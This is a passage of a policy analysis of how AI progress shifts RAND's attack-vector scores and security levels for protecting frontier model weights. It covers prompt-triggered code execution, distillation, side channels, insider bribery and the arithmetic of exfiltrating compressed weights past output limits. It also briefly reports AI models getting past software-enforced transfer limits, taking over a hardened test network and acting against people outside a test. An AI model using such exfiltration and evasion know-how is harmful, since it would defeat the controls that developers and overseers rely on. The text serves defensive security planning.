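In prompt-triggered code execution, an attacker writes a prompt that gets a model to run harmful commands. AI has probably affected this route more by changing companies' systems than by making attackers more capable. Companies now let models read messages, edit code and use other services, which creates openings that didn't exist in 2024 but also gives developers more reason to guard against such prompts. It is unknown whether these changes make theft easier overall.

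Model extraction means working out the weights from a model's answers. The experts RAND consulted rated this anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, but recovering terabytes of weights is a very different task, and there is no public sign that AI has made it possible.

Distillation uses a model's answers to train a different model that behaves like it. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six AI companies based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the aim is to capture a model's outputs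 and understand how it reasons. RAND's score of 2 for OC3 and OC4 may therefore be too low for a well-funded AI company. But those companies already had the staff and computers to train models, which an amateur lacks. Distillation also leaves the original weights with the developer.

### Wiretaps, side channels and isolated networks

Eavesdropping equipment is often cheap; RAND says the materials for a simple laser microphone cost a few dollars. It is harder to get the device within range of a useful conversation, or to get access to the cables that carry the data. AI can transcribe and sort hundreds of hours of recordings, but somebody has to make the recordings first. The alleged bugging at OpenAI depended on an employee who could enter the building. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see the case as a reason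 for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

A side-channel attack infers secrets from signs of a machine's activity, such as its power use, sound or radio emissions. Many experts told RAND that this is too slow to extract a full set of weights, but it can reveal a key that unlocks them. One published attack recovered keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment. An attacker still has to get close to the right machine, and AI doesn't help with that. Of the routes judged "unchanged", this one is the least certain, because AI could help interpret the signals and some side channels work through software. RAND cites a study that identified passwords from the sound of typing, picked up by a mobile phone's microphone.

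Isolated networks have no connection to the internet, so attackers usually rely on someone carrying a USB stick across the gap. RAND cites a review of 17 malicious programs that crossed such gaps over 15 years, all suspected of links to states. AI could help write such a program, but an AI agent normally depends on a model running on large servers elsewhere, and it would lose contact with that model once it crossed the gap. However, one expert told RAND that accidental connections occur about 300 times a year on highly classified networks, and a program already inside could wait for one.

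### Physical access

Tools for physical attacks were affordable before AI could help much. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs $180, which even an amateur can afford. According to RAND, capable attackers can also anonymously hire local criminals to get into a building. AI might help to find and instruct these criminals, but the attacker still has to pay someone who can be arrested and may talk.

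Breaking into protected hardware takes a laboratory and practical skill. RAND's examples include freezing memory chips, removing a chip's cover and firing lasers at a working circuit. An attacker can learn the theory from an AI model, but one who has only a single stolen device can't make many mistakes without ruining it.

Biological weapons have a similar physical bottleneck, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that automated laboratories are already easing it. Nothing comparable seems to be making it easier to get past a data centre's guards.

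Electronic locks, cameras and alarms are the exception, because they run on software. RAND scored evading them as infeasible for anyone below OC4, yet it mentions activists who got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras. A model that finds flaws in browsers can presumably find them in a lock's control system too. But someone still has to enter the building, and no public test covers AI-assisted hacking combined with physical entry.

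### Suppliers

RAND gave OC2 attackers a 2 for attacks through a company's services and equipment, and OC3 attackers a 4. The true score for a small, skilled team is probably now closer to 4. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, through another company's software, is the best evidence for this change.

There is less evidence about tampering with code that many companies download. These attacks depend partly on volume, and AI makes it easier to produce many malicious packages. RAND reports that in 2024 the main public library of Python software briefly stopped accepting new accounts after attackers flooded it with such packages. A developer that checks every outside component would be safe from most of these attacks, but popular machine-learning tools use so many components that RAND doubts they would pass a strict review.

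Tampering with physical equipment is as hard as it was before AI. An attacker who wants to alter a server before delivery still needs access to a factory, a warehouse or a shipment.

Vendors that hold a customer's data could be a weak point, since many are no better protected than other small companies. But a crime syndicate, ShinyHunters, carried out the clearest recent attack of this kind, and RAND already thought such groups were capable of such attacks. We don't know whether a lone attacker could now do the same.

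### Bribery, extortion and influence

RAND's scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, the largest increase between neighbouring classes in its table. A lone attacker with $10,000 can't offer a well-paid engineer enough to risk prison, and a threat from a stranger with no associates may not be credible. The increase may also be partly because OC3 includes insiders, who know which colleagues are unhappy.

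AI doesn't supply the money, threats or inside knowledge needed to bribe or coerce an employee, though it can help an attacker prepare an approach. RAND points out that the employee needn't know the request is improper. For instance, an attacker might offer a fee for trying out a new product. But that is social engineering with a payment attached, and the table's social engineering row already covers AI's effect on it.

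Leverage over a whole organisation usually comes from investments, grants or legal pressure, and approved access comes from paying or legally compelling its leaders. Both require a lot of money or a government's powers. Candidate placement is the only vector in this category that AI has probably changed, and only for crime syndicates that target companies with remote hiring.

### Vectors reserved for states in 2024

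RAND says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table contains nine that fit this description. The numbers in brackets are the scores for OC4 and OC5:

- intentional backdoors (2, 2)
- model extraction (2, 3)
- side-channel attacks (2, 3)
- evading physical access control systems (3, 5)
- penetrating physical hardware security (2, 3)
- armed break-in (2, 4)
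- military takeover (1, 2)
- candidate placement (3, 5)
- leverage over the organisation (3, 5)

The count of eight is correct if it excludes military takeover, which RAND considers infeasible even for OC4. The same report's summary gives a rougher figure of "about a dozen" vectors that only states could use.

Four of the nine theft routes are physical and two involve people. Side-channel attacks usually need equipment near the target, and backdoors need power over a manufacturer or a standard. Model extraction is the only route an outsider could carry out with just a computer and an account. AI can therefore give attackers little help with most of the routes. It has probably brought one within reach of weaker attackers, though only at some companies, and its effect on two others is unknown.

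Non-state attackers could already use most of the vectors that AI has changed. Of the 14 that have probably become easier, RAND thought six were feasible for amateurs (OC1), another five for OC2 and another two for OC3. It thought only states could manage the last, candidate placement. The most likely change is therefore that OC2 or OC1 attackers can do what once took OC3. A developer that already defends itself against crime syndicates will mostly face familiar attacks from many more people. The state-only vectors remain hard, but that gives the developer little protection, because a thief who finds a route through software doesn't need them.

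### Getting terabytes out

A thief who reaches the weights still has to copy them to an outside machine, a step RAND doesn't score separately. Brown and colleagues give the example of a model with 1.8 trillion weights stored at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes in total. Copying it takes 8 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 33 days at 10 megabits per second. RAND defines an amateur operation as lasting several days, so an amateur could not finish over the slower connection, however good their hacking was. An OC2 attacker, who has several weeks, might just manage.

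Compression weakens this protection. In tests on a small model, Brown and colleagues shrank the weights about sixteenfold with little loss of ability after some retraining. At that ratio, the 33 days would fall to about two, and an amateur has that much time. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, but Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better. The thief would also need computing power to retrain the stolen copy and restore its abilities.

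Much tighter limits would still work. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits output to about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, the full model would take 20 years to steal, and a copy compressed sixteenfold would take 15 months, longer than the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation. For SL5, RAND sets a fixed limit of 50 gigabytes a month for a completely isolated network. The compressed copy, at 225 gigabytes, could leave the network in less than five months if the several people who must approve each transfer did so.

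A popular public service couldn't operate under such limits. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about 30 kilobytes of text a day, or 3 terabytes in total, which is nearly the size of the model. That service would use up a yearly allowance of 5 per cent of the model's size in about an hour and a half. Splitting the service between sites, each with its own allowance, would help, but it would take thousands of them. Limits this tight therefore suit research copies and small deployments better.

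For public services, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the data a server sends out comes from running the model. The check is meant to slow a hidden transfer of the weights from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 towards SL4.

A longer transfer helps the defender only if somebody is likely to notice it. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance of spotting the transfer each day, a 33-day transfer succeeds about 18 per cent of the time (0.95³³) and a two-day transfer about 90 per cent. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of only 0.1 per cent, which would let even the 33-day transfer succeed 97 per cent of the time. No developer has published a measured daily detection rate.

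AI can help a thief get past limits that software enforces, as GPT-6 Astra did once in OpenAI's tests. But AI can't push more data through a slow cable, so limits built into hardware should hold up much better as attackers' models improve. A thief could avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive, since a 4-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, but that requires someone inside the building with access to the right machine.

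## Keeping inventories and security levels current

In 2024, RAND put an asterisk next to seven attack vectors that could change very rapidly. AI has probably made 14 vectors easier for weaker attackers, including three of those seven: social engineering, flaws in machine-learning software, and tampering with the machine-learning supply chain. The other 11 are among the 31 unmarked vectors. The asterisks were therefore little help in predicting where weaker attackers would gain, since AI probably eased 43 per cent of the marked vectors and 35 per cent of the unmarked ones.

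This comparison is a little unfair to RAND, because an attack can change without clearly becoming easier, as happened with prompt-triggered code execution. But a developer that used the asterisks to decide which ratings to recheck would have skipped zero-days, where AI's progress has been easiest to see.

### Re-scoring zero-days at scale

In 2024 RAND gave OC2 attackers a score of 1 for access to zero-days at scale, which puts the defences at SL3. If a panel of experts now concluded that a lone professional with AI had a 25 per cent chance of success, the OC2 score would rise to 2 and the defences would move to SL2.

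A company at SL2 would then have to plan for a thief who still has zero-days left after the first few fail. The most relevant measure in RAND's benchmarks is probably a second independent layer of security, which first appears at SL3. The company would have to add that layer to keep its SL2 rating.

There isn't enough evidence yet to say that this score should rise. But a small difference of opinion can change the security level, since an estimate of 19 per cent leaves the defences at SL3 and one of 21 per cent moves them to SL2. A later rise from 21 to 39 per cent would nearly double the thief's chances without changing the level. RAND's experts disagreed about this vector more than about most, so two equally qualified panels could easily assign it to different levels.

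The rule also hides most of what AI has changed. Of the 14 vectors that have probably become easier, only three seem likely to change security level. Code flaws in access control systems and neglected logins would drop from SL3 to SL2, and candidate placement from SL4 to SL3. The defences against the other 11 were already at SL1 or SL2.

### How a network can lose a level

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system can stop, so a network can drop a level while its defences stay the same. Suppose an OC2 attacker can try three independent routes into an SL2 network, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. At least one route works 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), so the network stops most OC2 attackers, as SL2 requires. If AI raises each chance to 25 per cent, at least one route works 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75³). The network now fails against most OC2 attackers,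 so it is at best SL1.

This can happen even if no defence moves under RAND's rule, so a developer that checked only its list of measures would find nothing missing.

Analysts who record AI's help by moving attackers up a class would instead call the lone professional with AI an OC3 attacker. They would keep the same network at SL2 because it still stops a professional without AI. But few professional hackers are likely to keep working without AI, so the SL2 rating would indicate protection against a kind of attacker that is becoming rare.

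### RAND's 2026 inventory

In July 2026, RAND adapted its inventory to the theft of know-how (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues). The new version lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and describes five levels of protection, each of which includes the 2024 measures for the matching weight-security level. It keeps the 2024 attacker classes, so one professional with $10,000 is still classed as OC2, regardless of how much AI that money can buy.

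Most of their evidence comes from a two-day workshop held in San Francisco in May 2025, fourteen months before publication. Ten experts attended, and another ten contributed in writing. These 20 participants included one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, and most of the others worked in security. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and asked for comments on a draft. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about an eightfold increase between the workshop and publication.

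RAND's trial with human participants became outdated even faster. RAND published it on 28 May 2026 and reported on 25 June that newer AI agents help novices more. Anyone who had based a score on the trial would have had to reconsider it after four weeks.

#### What the new list leaves out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their vectors as inherited from 2024 and six as new, but their table doesn't quite match this. Only 30 of the 2024 vectors have a row of their own. The missing eight are:

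- zero-days at scale
- password cracking
- intentional backdoors
- code flaws in access control systems
- alternative logins
- tampering with the machine-learning supply chain
- distillation
- access that the organisation approves

The total is still 44 because the table includes eight other vectors, such as seduction and leaks through coding assistants, that RAND didn't list in 2024 and the researchers don't mark as new.

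The researchers seem to have merged some of the missing vectors into broader ones. For example, they discuss poisoned machine-learning components under outside code. The omission of zero-days at scale is harder to explain. The appendix describes individual zero-days and then moves on to stolen credentials without giving a reason. One possible reason is that stealing a short document may require far fewer flaws than stealing terabytes of weights.

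The omission doesn't remove any defences, since the 2024 measures still apply. But the new list doesn't help developers determine whether AI has made zero-days at scale available to weaker attackers.

#### Why the old and new scores aren't comparable

The 2024 scores represent an attack's chance of success. For the 2026 scores, experts rated each attack on a two-point scale, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. If 20 experts all think an attack works 30 per cent of the time, it scores 2 on the 2024 scale. The same attack could score 5 in 2026 if they all consider a 30 per cent chance feasible. A higher score in 2026 may therefore reflect a different question rather than stronger attackers.

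This makes one large difference hard to interpret. In 2024 RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for tampering with outside code. The 2026 experts considered software supply-chain attacks feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, which would move the defences from SL2 to SL1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the high scores to how easily anyone can exploit open-source software and to defenders' own mistakes, not to AI. The target matters too, because a company's know-how is stored on many more machines than its weights are.

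In the list of vectors, AI appears mostly as a weak point inside the company. A coding assistant might show an employee code that the employee has no permission to read, or an attacker might poison training data so that a model later reveals secrets. An appendix includes attacks by AI agents among the labels the researchers used to sort their notes, so the experts may well have discussed such attacks, but the attacker classes don't account for AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in their conclusion that their assessments will need review as capabilities advance, but they don't set a date.

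### How other standards and policies handle change

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, addresses only the highest security level. It uses RAND's definition of OC5, which requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge. AI progress affects this definition less than the others because the expertise required rises as public knowledge grows.

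The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as a research network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how much data can leave the area that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it substantially and are inviting evidence that could change the requirements. The draft does not include specific defences against AI models that try to copy themselves out, which they have left to later versions.

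In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) consider AI-equipped attackers more directly. They warn that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers, speeds up the development of zero-day attacks and makes fully autonomous attacks possible. They also count AI agents among a data centre's insiders. The draft has no attacker classes or security levels, so it has no ratings that could go out of date, but a company can't use it to work out which attackers its defences can stop.

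RAND noted in 2024 that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. This makes the frameworks easier to adapt, but without a shared idea of which attackers to defend against, organisations can reach wildly different conclusions about how much security is enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) offers a way to combine the two approaches. It finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training and recommends adding a supplement, called an overlay, to a proven catalogue of measures. Thiergart and colleagues also use an overlay. An overlay should be quicker to update than a complete standard because its writers need to revise only the parts specific to AI.

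#### Developers' own policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 2025 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nine other companies. Their common elements include capability thresholds, which are the points at which a model's abilities require new safeguards, and measures to protect weights. Under such a policy, progress in a developer's own models can trigger stricter security, which makes sense because a more capable model is more dangerous if stolen.

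However, a threshold for the developer's own models doesn't account for the possibility that the thief may be using a rival's model or an open-weight one. The problem is smaller for the leading companies, whose own models usually show new hacking abilities months before open-weight models do. When OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, for instance, it also learned roughly what attackers might be able to do the following year.

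AI can also change what a security commitment requires. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded some attackers from one of its security standards, including about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources or backing and could build new attacks from zero-days. If AI gives the same skill to groups without such resources, the exclusion wouldn't cover them, and Anthropic would have to stop more capable attackers than it had in mind. The policy did call for a plan to revise the threat model over time.

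| Document | Attackers | How it deals with change |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | All five classes | Expects the benchmarks to need corrections |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | The same five classes | Expects to revisit the assessments, with no date |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | OC5 | Numbered versions and a list of open questions |
| Guo and Tomlinson, 2026 | No classes | Public comments on the draft until 25 September |
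| Company policies that METR compared, 2025 | Differ between companies | Thresholds for what AI models can do |

### Four ways to keep ratings current

#### Fixed review dates

Yearly reviews are easy to plan but can miss a lot of AI progress. At AISI's estimated rate, the tasks that AI can complete become almost six times as long in a year and 1.6 times as long in three months. SaferAI needed eight weeks for one ransomware scenario, so experts couldn't realistically re-estimate all 190 of RAND's scores every quarter, though they might manage just the scores for software vectors.

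*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. One option it derives for AI is a government-enforced standard with quarterly risk reports, inspections and independent penetration tests, in which government testers try to break in. The reports and inspections mainly check whether a company meets its requirements, and a company can fully meet requirements that are outdated. The penetration tests are more useful for updating the requirements, because testers can break into a company that meets all of them.

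#### Reviews triggered by events

Reviewers could also reassess a score whenever a test result, a model release or a real attack casts doubt on it. The events of 2026 show how this might have worked.

| Month in 2026 | Event | Ratings to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview writes exploits for known and unknown flaws | Known flaws and both zero-day vectors |
| June | RAND finds that agents help novices more than chatbots did | OC1 and OC2 scores for known flaws |
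| August | Z.ai prepares to publish GLM-5.3's weights | The same vectors, for attackers without access to the best closed models |
| October | Cathedral discloses its break-in at Anthropic | Services and equipment from suppliers |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra takes over AISI's hardened network in every run | Gaining higher permissions and misconfiguration |

If RAND held its review every January, it would not have considered any of these events until 2027. A review triggered by events could have taken place in April and given developers a warning more than four months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

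The trigger for a review has to be sensitive enough to catch models that succeed only some of the time. If reviewers act when a model completes a whole simulated attack at least once in ten runs, a weak model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would set off a review about 40 per cent of the time. Requiring three successes would cut this to about 1 per cent, but would also miss a model with a 30 per cent success rate nearly 40 per cent of the time. The more sensitive trigger seems better, because a needless review takes some experts' time, while a missed one could leave a gap for months.

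A trigger for updating a score works only if someone is testing for or reporting the change. No standard test measures whether AI has made bribery or candidate placement easier, so the scores for those attacks would still need a fixed review date.

#### Scores as ranges

A range would show how certain the experts are. If their estimates for OC2 and zero-days at scale ranged from 10 to 35 per cent, RAND could publish a score of "1 to 2", and developers would know that the defences might belong at SL2. Ranges would also show disagreements between professions. Some of the cybersecurity experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted doubted that advanced physical security was necessary or worth its cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought it essential against states. A single score for a physical attack could therefore change only because different people attended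 the workshop.

But RAND's rule requires a single score. The cautious choice, the top of each range, could make the levels useless. If every range reached one point above the 2024 score, even amateurs would score at least 2 on all 38 vectors, so the defences against all of them, including military takeover, would belong at SL1. It would be more practical to use the most likely score for expensive measures and the top of the range for cheap ones, such as meeting new employees in person.

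#### Red-teaming with AI agents

In red-teaming, a company has its own staff or hired testers attack it. Testers who use AI agents can check directly whether a network still stops a given class of attacker. To imitate OC2, for example, a company could give one professional the time and budget that RAND allows that class.

A single failed attack proves little. If the attempts are independent, it takes 14 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the attacker's chance of success is below 20 per cent (0.8¹⁴ is about 4 per cent). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardened network, 14 runs would cost about $2,400, though attacks on a real company would probably take longer. Repeated runs with one model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so the testers should use several models and vary their methods.

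Red-teaming agents also can't test whether an employee would take a bribe, and they can cause real harm, as AISI found when agents acted against people outside a test. Companies have little reason to publish their failures. Government testers could combine results from several developers, so that RAND or a similar body could update its scores without revealing whose network had failed.

### Plans that take years

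The main objection to frequent updates is that developers can't rebuild a data centre whenever a new model comes out, and a builder might reasonably ask which version of the scores to build for. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. They warn that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that developers have to approach chip makers early, because they can't influence a finished design.

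This is less of a problem than it seems for most slow projects, because they protect against attacks that AI has changed little. For example, Thiergart and colleagues call for shielding against radio emissions and for entrances with two interlocking doors, so that an intruder can't follow an employee inside. A higher score for zero-days doesn't change the need for either. The measures that AI has made more urgent, such as faster patching, tighter permissions and better monitoring, usually take days to months to put in place. Reviewers could therefore recheck the software vectors often and the physical ones every few years.

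The objection is strongest for chips. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the computer around them. AI is making such takeovers easier, but new chips can't arrive quickly. A chip ordered in 2026 for use in 2029 will face attackers with three more years of AI progress. At AISI's estimated rate, AI would by then complete tasks about 200 times as long as it could in 2026. The trend isn't reliable that far ahead, but it is a good reason to design for the strongest attacker that experts consider plausible in 2029 instead of for today's scores.

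Waiting until the scores settle is also risky. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably come only after AI can automate AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need level 3 or higher within several years to consider starting now on secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks, even if they don't yet know which level.

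Dating the security levels could make changes to them easier to manage. If RAND published an "SL3, 2026 edition", a developer could finish a building to that edition, and its customers and regulators could see when a newer one existed. The developer would not have to restart the building when the level changed, but it would have to show which attackers the older design still stops.
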